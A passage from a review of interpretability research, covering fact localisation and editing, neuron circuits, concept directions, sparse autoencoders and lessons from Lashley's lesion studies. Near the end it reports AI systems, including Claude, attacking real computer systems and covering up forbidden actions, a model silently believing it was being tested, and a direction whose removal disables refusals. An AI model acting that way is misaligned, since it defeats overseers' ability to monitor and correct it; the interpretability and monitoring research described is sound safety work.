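Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for layers and word positions instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, they record the model's internal states.
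2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the words "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean state, at one word and one layer.

The indirect effect of that state is

P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted).

In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring only the neurons' contribution in the middle layers recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring only attention's contribution recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that neurons in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

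They tested this by rewriting facts. Their editing method, ROME, treats the outgoing weights of one layer's neurons as a matrix memory of the kind Kohonen described in 1972. The key *k* is the pattern of activations for the subject, and the value *v* is the output that would make the model give the new answer. ROME changes the weights *W* to

W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk,

where *C* records how strongly the neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*.

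A small example without *C* has two neurons with outgoing weights 2 and 0. The key (1, 1) gives an output of 2, and the edit should raise it to 6. Dividing the missing 4 by the key's dot product with itself, which is 2, gives 2, so the edit adds 2 to each weight. The new weights, 4 and 2, give 6 for this key. The key (1, −1) still gives 2 because it is at right angles to the edited key. Outputs for keys that overlap with the edited key would change, and *C* is meant to keep those changes small.

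On a standard set of 10,000 facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. This is evidence that a layer contains an editable memory, but not that a single neuron holds a fact, because the edit involves every neuron that is active in the key.

### Tracing does not predict where edits work

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. For each fact and several layers, they compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit that installed a false answer. They measured success as

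(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before),

where *P* is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.

At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

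ROME's average score was above 96 percent in every layer the researchers tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tested other editing methods, and tried erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variation.

Hase and colleagues explain that an edit can override a fact without changing the stored fact itself. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. If the layers that recall "France" add 5 to its score, and an edit elsewhere adds 8 to the score for "Sweden", the model will answer "Sweden" even though the old fact is still there. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They still see value in tracing, which they think shows where information passes during a run. However, a successful edit is weak evidence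 that the edited layer stored the fact.

### Facts, grammar and rewording

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including ones they had not used in the search, such as "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words occur together.

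Removing these neurons changed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2 percent of cases. For facts, they cite tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded 1.66 to 47.86 percent of the time. They argue that the rest of the model determines the final output.

ROME edits succeeded far more often but were narrow. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with Rome but still wrote that Ottawa was the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons store patterns of expression instead of knowledge. A less sweeping explanation is that the model stores a separate copy of a fact for each way of prompting for it, and the edit changed only one.

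Chen, Cao and colleagues provide some support for this in *Knowledge Localization* (2024). They found the knowledge neurons for each wording of a fact, then calculated the share that appeared for more than one wording. If three wordings select neurons 1 and 2, neurons 2 and 3, and neurons 4 and 5, only neuron 2 repeats, so the score is one in five, or 0.2. In Llama-3-8B, 77 percent of facts fell below the researchers' threshold under all three search methods, with average scores of about 0.03. Even the facts above the threshold averaged less than 0.2.

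For the inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording had almost no effect on the other wordings, with a score of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score to 0.40 but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. So most of these facts had no small, fixed set of neurons that an editor could remove without making the model worse at other text.

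### Facts planted in known places

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers have had to check one localisation method against another. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that this is circular, since two methods can agree and both be wrong. They instead planted facts in places they chose beforehand.

They trained two models, with one billion and seven billion weights, on personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the trainable weights, so that training on a group's details changed only those weights. They then used existing "unlearning" methods to try to remove the details of three groups and keep the rest.

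The methods stopped the models from giving the details, but they were very imprecise in which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers specified which weights a simple method should change, it removed the details more thoroughly and resisted the attacks better.

This fits the results of Hase and colleagues. An editing method can override a fact by changing weights in many places, but to erase it reliably, the method has to change the weights that hold it. Testing only the model's answers cannot show whether a fact was erased or overridden. The planted facts are unusual, though, because Boglioni and colleagues scattered them at random over hundreds of millions of weights in the larger model. A method that fails to find these might do better with facts learned in ordinary training.

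Other recent work has improved editing without settling where facts are. *SCAN* (2026) reports near-perfect scores after 1,000 consecutive edits. Its attributions for facts in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B peak in both the shallow and the middle-to-deep layers, and about half of the important components are at the last token of the prompt. Dai and colleagues had found most knowledge neurons in the top layers of BERT, while Yona and colleagues found most entity cells in the first six layers. The two groups looked for different things. Dai and colleagues reworded a single fact, whereas Yona and colleagues varied the facts and kept the subject the same, so their search favours neurons that identify the subject.

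*ALOE* (2026) separates the problem of what an edit should write from the problem of which internal states should trigger it. If the trigger is too narrow, the edit fails when someone rewords the question, and if it is too broad, editing a person's birthplace may also change their employer. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study, QAEdit, which found that edits can become less successful when people ask natural questions and the model answers freely. The components that matter may also change during training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against relying on a fixed map of a model that is still learning, although it found that gradient-based scores could identify some of the components that would matter later.

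### Sparse circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for neurons as units of explanation, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of neurons that can do a task without the others. The main task was subject-verb agreement, for example choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". In Llama-3.1-8B, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

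They scored the neurons, kept the highest-ranked ones and set all the others to their average activations. Let *m* be the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. They measured

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m_full is the preference of the intact model and m_none the preference with every neuron at its average. If these are 5 and 1, and the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit removed and everything else intact. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. The second test matters because spare copies elsewhere in the network would keep the score above 0.

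About 200 neurons, less than 0.05 percent of the model's total, came close to perfect on both measures. Arora and colleagues attribute this to two changes from earlier work. They measured each neuron's own activation, whereas others had measured the output of a whole layer after the weights had mixed the neurons together. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with a score called RelP, which holds the network's nonlinear steps fixed at their values for the current prompt.

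RelP also corrects the double counting that occurs when a network multiplies two signals that depend on the same input. For example, the product of 2*x* and 3*x* is 6*x*². At *x* = 1, the output is 6, but *x* times the gradient is 12. RelP halves the gradient at such multiplications, so the credit adds up to the output.

With these changes, neuron circuits were about as small and accurate as circuits of features from sparse autoencoders. Those features reproduce the model's activity imperfectly, so a circuit built from them leaves an error that nobody can interpret. Neuron circuits avoid this error because neurons are part of the model itself. Tests on two Gemma-2 models gave similar results.

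In another experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. On 50 such questions, they also multiplied the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron by factors from 0 to 2. In most cases, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The test was milder than the one for entity cells because it never reversed the sign of the neuron's activation. The result counts against the prediction that no single neuron matters much.

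Even in a small circuit, a single neuron can have more than one meaning. One of the most important neurons for agreement took negative values on plural subjects in English and positive values on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Attention also kept working throughout the main tests, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The researchers did not report whether removing these neurons would harm performance on other tasks.

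### Language neurons in 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, did test for that kind of specificity by looking for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion weights. They ranked neurons by gradient × activation on 32 sentences in each language, set the top fraction to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted 12 new sentences in each. They defined a set's selectivity as the damage to its own language minus the damage to the other.

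| Model | Selectivity of Chinese neurons | Selectivity of English neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +2.8 | +3.7 |
| Ministral-8B | +6.8 | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.8 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +8.8 | −4.2 |

Removing Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. Removing English neurons hurt English significantly more in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the "English" neurons hurt Chinese more than English.

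Part of this asymmetry might arise because Chinese is more fragile in many models. Suppose any such lesion harms Chinese by *b* more than English, and removing a language's own neurons harms that language by an extra *s*. The selectivity is then *s* + *b* for Chinese and *s* − *b* for English. For Llama-3.1-8B, *s* is 4.55 and *b* is 5.25, so general fragility could hide a real effect for English. Adding the two selectivities cancels *b*, and the sum was significantly positive in all 17 models. Chinese selectivity was also lower in the seven Qwen models (1.0 to 3.3) than in the other ten (4.6 to 9.8). The Qwen models come from a Chinese company and presumably saw more Chinese in training. Bullinaria's networks likewise lost their less firmly learned items first.

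But the apparent difference between the languages disappeared when Wu and colleagues changed the score, which fragility cannot explain. In nine of the models, they re-ranked neurons by how much more active they were for one language than the other. Selectivity was then significant in seven of the nine models for each language.

The two papers are compatible because a model can rely on few neurons for a task even if those neurons also serve other tasks. Arora and colleagues asked whether a few neurons were enough for one narrow choice. They compared sentences that differed only in grammatical number, which removes most of what the sentences share. Wu and colleagues asked whether neurons served one whole language without affecting another. Both papers found that the result depends on the score used. Arora and colleagues, for example, needed RelP for their neuron circuits to match learned features.

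### How far the credit spreads

The fourth prediction was that attribution would spread credit thinly over many neurons. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so an even spread over one layer would give each neuron about 0.007 percent of the output score. Every neuron in the Dallas circuit received at least 0.5 percent, more than 70 times as much. Contributions of opposite sign can cancel, which inflates each neuron's share of the total, but if cancellation explained these large shares, thousands of neurons should have passed the 0.5 percent threshold instead of 257.

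The prediction therefore fails for a code spread evenly over the network. But a few hundred neurons are still far more than one or a handful. Their shares also cannot be added across layers, because if an early neuron drives a later one, both receive credit for the same contribution.

A list of high-scoring neurons is good evidence that a model relies on them if removing them worsens performance on new prompts for the task, and does so more than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Without such a test, even the neurons' preference for the concept may be partly due to chance. When Wu and colleagues picked the neurons most selective for a concept in one model, the gap between their responses to the concept and to other text was about six times the normal spread, but only about twice the normal spread on new text. Forcing such a neuron to stay active made the output worse instead of producing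 the concept.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, proposes a way to make such lists repeatable. To find neurons for Python's "for" loop, he generates programs that contain the loop and others that use the word "for" only in another role, such as in a comment. He takes the difference between a neuron's average activations on the two sets and divides it by the neuron's normal spread on ordinary code. He repeats the measurement with new programs to see how much the result changes by chance. Two random lists that each contain 5 percent of the neurons will share about 5 percent of their members, so only an overlap well above that is meaningful. This method measures what a neuron responds to much better, but finding out what the model uses the neuron for still requires changing its activation.

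The length of a list is also partly the researcher's choice, as with the four knowledge neurons per fact. Even a short list can include neurons that are necessary for many concepts. Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Chang and colleagues searched for the neurons behind particular passages that a model had memorised. The study found that attribution picked largely the same neurons for different passages.

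## Looking for concepts in groups of neurons

The fifth prediction was that a weighted sum over many neurons would identify a concept that no single neuron represents. Such a set of weights is a direction, which an experimenter can remove from a network much as one removes a neuron. This works well for a concept the researcher has picked in advance. Listing all of a network's concepts is much harder. Anthropic's interpretability team had long worked towards a complete account of this kind, but in 2026 it turned most of its attention to other work.

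### Finding and removing a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. Suppose two neurons have average activations of (10, 5) for outdoor photographs with a cat and (4, −3) for outdoor photographs without one. The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10. Dividing by the length gives the direction *d* = (0.6, 0.8).

A linear probe is a small classifier that learns the weights instead. It estimates the probability of a cat as

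p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b))),

where *x* is the list of activations. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until *p* is close to 1 for cats and close to 0 for everything else. Dividing *w* by its length then gives a direction. A probe can give little weight to a neuron that varies a lot for unrelated reasons, which a difference of means cannot do.

To remove the direction, the experimenter replaces *x* with

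x − (x·d)d.

For an outdoor cat, *x*·*d* is 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10. Subtracting 10 times *d* leaves (4, −3), the average for outdoor photographs without a cat.

Suppose later layers classify a photograph as showing a cat when the "cat" readout, with weights (0.6, 0.8), is above 3. They also use a readout with weights (0.8, −0.6) to determine whether the photograph was taken outdoors.

| Change | Activations | "Cat" readout | "Outdoors" readout |
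|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 5) | 10 | 5 |
| Neuron 1 set to zero | (0, 5) | 4 | −3 |
| Neuron 2 set to zero | (10, 0) | 6 | 8 |
| Direction *d* removed | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 |

Removing either neuron distorts "outdoors", but the network can still detect a cat. Removing the direction eliminates "cat" without changing "outdoors".

That result depends on which photographs without cats are used for comparison. If those had been indoor photographs averaging (0, 0), the difference of means would have been (10, 5). Removing that direction would have left (0, 0) and erased "outdoors" along with "cat".

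Finding a direction also doesn't show that the network uses it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network.

Changing the activity along a direction is a better test. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) added a direction for "France" to the middle of a small language model. He then compared the model's predictions with those it makes when the text really mentions France, using a measure that is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Adding a difference-of-means direction reduced the gap from 0.77 to 0.45 and made related words such as "Paris" and "French" more likely. For "ocean", the gap fell from 0.60 to 0.31. Another plausible direction for the same concept had a very different effect. When Oskin added the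 model's own code for the word, late in the network, the gap grew to between 13 and 30, because the edit mainly made the model more likely to output the word itself.

Oskin also cites a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction that controls whether chat models refuse a request. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The fifth prediction holds up well for concepts like these.

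### Copies or a distributed code?

If removing any one neuron does nothing, the network may hold many copies of a concept or may spread it over many neurons. Single-neuron ablation doesn't show which, and Oskin's main experiment addressed this question.

He built his model from units that are meant to be easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. Each unit calculates two operands, A and B, both between 0 and 1. Some units output A × B, which is high only when both operands are high. Others output A × (1 − B), which is high only when A is high and B is low. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, the two outputs are 0.72 and 0.18.

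An operand is easiest to read if it is always close to 0 or 1, so Oskin trained the model with a penalty of *v*(1 − *v*) on each operand value *v*. This is greatest at 0.5 and zero at both ends. The penalty backfired, and only 2 percent of the operands in the neuron layers ended up both decisive and responsive to the input. Most had become stuck at a constant value. The average penalty equals

μ(1 − μ) − variance,

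where μ is the operand's mean. An operand that is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. An operand stuck at 0 has a penalty of 0 as well, and is easier to learn.

Oskin fixed this by adding a second penalty on any operand whose variance falls below 0.003. A useful operand that is active on only 1 percent of tokens has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so it avoids the penalty. He also let training determine how much each unit behaves like an ordinary neuron. In the resulting model, 78 percent of these operands were decisive and responsive, and the model predicted text about as well as a conventional one.

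Removing any single A × B unit had almost no effect on the model's predictions. Removing all of them raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.65 nats. That means the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by nearly half. To find out why no single unit mattered, Oskin tested each layer as follows:

1. He recorded what the layer's A × B units together added to the model's internal state at each token. This gives a table with one row per token.
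2. He removed all of those units.
3. He added back an approximate copy of the table, in which every row was a mixture of the same *r* patterns. The number *r* is the rank of the copy.
4. He raised *r* until the model's predictions recovered.

The rows (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (3, 3, 0) are all multiples of one pattern, so a copy of rank 1 reproduces them exactly. The rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) need rank 3, because none of them is a mixture of the other two. Units that duplicate one another add no new patterns, so a layer full of duplicates should need a low rank.

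In the first layer, four patterns restored 95 percent of the effect. About 180 units carried each pattern, and these units were copies of one another, since the activation of one unit reproduced the pattern with a correlation above 0.9. In two of the last three layers, recovery took about 256 patterns. The code in these layers was distributed. Each operation the model relied on combined 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit correlated with it at only 0.4 to 0.7.

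The rank alone would not settle whether each concept has its own unit, because it counts patterns and not the units behind each pattern. A layer with 256 dedicated units for 256 different concepts would also need a rank of 256. The correlations rule this out. The near-zero effects of the ablations are also weak evidence, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Even if every unit had its own rare concept, dividing the 0.65 nats equally among the model's thousands of units would give each one less than a thousandth of a nat. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with overall accuracy in image networks.

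### Local tokens, distributed abstractions

In one late layer, Oskin also compared how well the best single unit and the best weighted sum of all the A × B units detected simple properties of a token. A score of 1 means perfect detection in new text, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Property of the token | Best single unit | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| New line | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
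| Punctuation | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Start of a word | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Capitalised word | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The weighted sum could have matched the best unit by giving every other unit a weight of zero, so its lower scores for new lines and digits presumably mean that it had fitted chance details of the training text. The fifth prediction fails for these properties, since the direction is never far better than the best unit.

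The distributed operations were more abstract. The clearest one responded to the boundaries of clauses and sentences, including words such as "But", "If" and "When". It involved 21 units, none of which could reproduce it alone. Similarly, in ordinary language models, names have been easier to find in single neurons than truthfulness has. But Oskin searched for the two kinds of property in different ways. He chose the simple ones in advance, and found the abstract operations by examining the directions that the layer used.

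### How training changes the result

Oskin then trained more versions of the model, with an extra penalty on operands that tend to be active together. With the strongest penalty, the average correlation between operands fell from 0.51 to 0.016, and the model predicted text as well as before.

In the original version, an average of about 21 later units read each concept, and changing a concept typically meant editing a group of 562 units. With the penalty, an average of 1.4 units read each concept, and editing one unit was enough to change it. The side effects on other text were about a hundred times smaller. However, each unit combined about 15 inputs instead of two.

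Credit for the model's outputs also became more concentrated. After "The cat is much bigger", a conventional model of the same size spread the credit for "than" over about 1,200 parts. Oskin's original version spread it over about 31, and the version with the penalty over about 15. But for some words, such as "be" after "They will never", hundreds of parts still shared the credit.

So models with the same training text and similar performance can differ in whether a single unit matters. Results from one network are therefore a poor guide to another, particularly if training differed. The penalty may also have drawbacks that Oskin did not measure, because shared parts might help a network combine familiar concepts in new ways. His models had only 125 million weights, and he trained each version once.

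### Sparse autoencoders

Difference of means and linear probes both need labelled examples of the concept. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a second network that learns to copy the first one's activations:

1. The encoder turns the activations *x* into a longer list of numbers, *f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*). Each number is the strength of one feature, and most of them should be zero for any given input.
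2. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which has a length of 1, and adds up the results: *x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … plus a constant.
3. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second, the sparsity penalty, discourages using many features at once, and λ sets its weight.

The set of directions is called a dictionary. A feature, on this definition, is any entry that helps to reproduce the activations using only a few entries at a time. Researchers name each feature after training by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so training does not ensure that the feature matches a human concept or a step in the network's calculation.

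In 2023, Anthropic's paper "Towards Monosemanticity" applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model and found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. According to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a human rater had scored the layer's neurons from 0 to 14 for how clear their meaning was, and the median neuron scored 0. In that layer, at least, concepts were much easier to find in directions than in single neurons.

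By 2024 researchers were applying the method to models with billions of weights, but the copies were still imperfect. One reason is that the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength, even when it has the feature's direction right. For example, if the true strength is 10 and λ is 1, (10 − *f*)² + *f* is lowest at *f* = 9.5.

These errors can make a model much worse. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with the best copies then available made a language model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Common ways of reporting the error hid this. Suppose a model's loss is 2 when intact, 10 with the layer's activations set to zero and 2.4 with the copy. The copy then recovers (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2) = 95 percent of the loss, which sounds excellent, even though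 a rise in loss from 2 to 2.4 is a serious drop in performance.

Another difficulty is that an autoencoder trained to minimise squared error will first copy the patterns that account for the most variation, and Oskin's study suggests that these may not be the ones the model relies on. In each layer, one pattern accounted for 74 to 90 percent of the variation in the A × B units' activity, but restoring that pattern alone in one late layer recovered only 3.7 percent of the lost performance.

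### Features that split

Researchers choose how many features to learn. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a summary of the 2023 work, describes this number as a "knob" for resolution. Using more features reveals finer distinctions in the model.

The example of the outdoor cat shows why features split as the dictionary grows. A dictionary with separate entries for "cat" and "outdoors" copies (10, 5) with strengths of 10 and 5, so the sparsity penalty is 15λ. A larger dictionary can add an entry for "outdoor cat" with the direction (0.89, 0.45). This entry copies (10, 5) equally well with a strength of about 11.2, which reduces the penalty to about 11.2λ. The combined entry also has an advantage in later designs that limit the number of active features, because it uses one feature instead of two.

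Once the dictionary has this entry, the "cat" feature may not activate for outdoor cats. A researcher who removes the "cat" feature will find that the network still recognises cats outdoors, and might conclude that the concept has a spare copy, even though only the dictionary has changed and not the network. This is a kind of absorption, in which a narrower feature takes over some of a broader one's cases. Barez and colleagues list it among the known problems of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features, features that never become active, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers.

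Simpler methods have often done as well or better on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that plain linear probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being evaluated, where adding a direction to the model's activity worked better than more complex methods. However, Oskin cites two studies in which changing a feature or neuron with a single clear meaning had fewer side effects.

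Group methods therefore address the warning when a researcher starts with a concept, finds a direction for it, and shows on new inputs that removing the direction abolishes that concept and spares similar ones. A researcher who instead starts with a dictionary and looks for the concept in a single entry can repeat with features the mistake made with single neurons. A feature that responds to cats, and whose removal impairs recognition of cats, may be one of several cat features, and a dictionary of a different size would divide cats among its features differently. A claim about a feature is more convincing if it holds when the dictionary's size and random starting point change, and if a direction found from labelled examples has the same effect.

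### The case for going back to neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks most networks don't need a dictionary. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image network that became a standard example of superposition. The network seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now believes they misinterpreted the circuit, because no later neuron uses that combination.

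He also retrained the same kind of network with an improved design but the same size and training images. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99 to 100 percent. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, his team classified about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of each neuron) as having one main job and another 7 percent as having two related jobs. The remaining 2 to 4 percent were unexplained.

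Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures grew gradually during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He also found that a smaller image network used a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for them. So splitting happens outside autoencoders too, and the number of neurons in a network affects which concepts a researcher will find in them.

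He calls all this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on how he treats weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes Goodfire's finding that discarding the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of language model raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. This suggests that weak responses matter little overall.

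Even if Cammarata is right about what neurons respond to, removing a neuron could still mislead a researcher. The first layer of Oskin's model had about 180 units for each operation. The researcher could interpret any of those units correctly and still see no effect from removing it.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to break models down into parts and describe how all the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives two reasons for this urgency. First, AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what a model was responding to when it acted. Second, newer models can solve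 more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes its written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither decision shows that networks have no concepts that researchers can locate. Both teams changed their goals partly because of what they wanted the research to achieve, and monitoring for one kind of bad behaviour doesn't require a complete dictionary.

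Lindsey reports more progress with tools that translate a model's activity into text. Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe activations in words, and the other to rebuild the activations from the description. During safety checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Other methods supported these findings.

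This tool replaces the learned dictionary with ordinary language. Its training rewards accurate copies of the activations and does not directly reward true descriptions. It may also struggle with concepts that have no name. Although 78 percent of the operands in Oskin's neuron layers were decisive and responsive, he could at first match only 39 percent to a nameable category of words. Adjusting for the different coding in each layer raised this to 65 percent. A sentence can describe more than a category of words can, so a text tool might do better with the rest, but some may represent distinctions that people have never needed to name.

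## How lesioning a brain differs from ablating a network

The warning applies a lesson from surgery on rats to experiments on neural networks. Most differences between rat brains and networks weaken the warning, because researchers can test a network far more precisely than Lashley could test a rat. But a network can make up for a missing part within a single run, which makes some ablation results harder to trust.

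### Three million cells at a time

*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) reports about 31 million nerve cells in a rat's cerebral cortex, including the hippocampus and the tissue around it. A lesion of 10 percent destroys about 3 million of them. The smallest lesion in Lashley's 1926 series, at 1.5 percent, would have removed about 465,000, slightly more than the number of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

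Lesions of this size provide only indirect evidence about single cells. Suppose a habit depended on one cell somewhere in the cortex. Destroying 10 percent of the cortex at a random place would abolish the habit in about one rat in ten and leave it intact in the rest. If the habit depended equally on 1,000 cells scattered at random, the same lesion would destroy between 80 and 120 of them in nearly every rat. Lashley's rats got steadily worse at the maze as the lesions got larger, which fits the second case much better.

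But 1,000 cells are only one in every 31,000 in the cortex, and 100,000 scattered cells would have produced much the same result. Mass action is therefore compatible with a code that uses only a tiny fraction of the cortex's cells. This makes the warning much weaker, because most of the dispute about networks is over whether a concept uses one neuron, a few dozen or many thousands.

### Collateral damage

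When Lashley burned away cortex, he also cut fibres that connected other areas and damaged blood vessels that supplied the surrounding tissue. A rat could therefore lose a habit because of damage that his diagrams did not show. He also could not undo an operation or repeat it on an identical brain.

Researchers who ablate a network have none of these problems. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that they know every connection exactly, can read every activation at once and can quickly make long series of changes. They can also restore a neuron and run the same prompt again, or try thousands of different ablations on identical copies. If two ablations of one network have different effects on the same prompt, the ablations must be the cause, whereas two of Lashley's rats with nearly equal lesions could differ enormously for reasons he never found.

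Even a precise ablation can have misleading effects. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that ablation can put a model into internal states that no input would produce. Greater precision reduces this risk only if the replacement activations are realistic.

### A simulated moth with damaged nerves

Ablation can also be a poor imitation of natural brain damage. In *Built to Last*, Delahunt, Maia and Kutz (2018) simulated the sense of smell of the moth *Manduca sexta*, then damaged the simulation either by ablating cells or by imitating swellings in nerve fibres, which are common after head injuries and let only some of a cell's signals through. They calculated that in a large population of similar cells, ablation should be 1.75 times as harmful, so ablating 20 percent of the cells should do as much damage as swellings in 35 percent.

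The comparison used at least 60 simulated moths for each type, place and severity of injury. The calculation worked for the roughly 30,000 receptor cells in the antennae, where many cells send the same kind of signal. It failed for the cells that carry signals deeper into the brain, which number only about five for each of 60 processing units. Ablating these cells did only about half as much harm as predicted.

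Thresholds in later cells could explain such a difference. Suppose a cell normally receives two inputs of strength 1 and fires if either is above 0.6. The cell still fires if one input is removed, but weakening both to 0.5 silences it, although the total loss of signal is the same. If the cell instead fires only when both inputs are above 0.4, removing one silences it and weakening both to 0.5 has no effect.

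Lashley's surgery destroyed tissue outright, so it was closer to ablation than a head injury is, although damaged cells may have survived at the edge of a lesion. The moth study is only a simulation with one output cell, but it suggests that conclusions about damage are hardest to transfer when there are few units and each has a distinct function, which is the case that matters for the warning.

### Habits and features

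Lashley's rats could already see, walk and remember before they learned to run a maze, and they used the habit only in the maze. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, often study features that a model uses constantly. For example, the difference between singular and plural affects a word in almost every English sentence, and it appears throughout a model's training.

A rat in a maze with eight blind alleys also has to make many choices, which may draw on several abilities, so damage in many places could cause errors. A test of verb agreement measures a single choice between two words. Pattern vision is probably the closest thing to a feature in Lashley's results, and it depended on a critical area. His maze experiments are therefore weak evidence about features such as grammatical number.

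They may be more relevant to facts that a model learned from a few documents. Researchers have had trouble finding a small, fixed set of neurons for most facts, though this could have other causes.

### Recovery before the test

Lashley waited at least a week after surgery before he retrained a rat, which gave its brain time to heal and reorganise.

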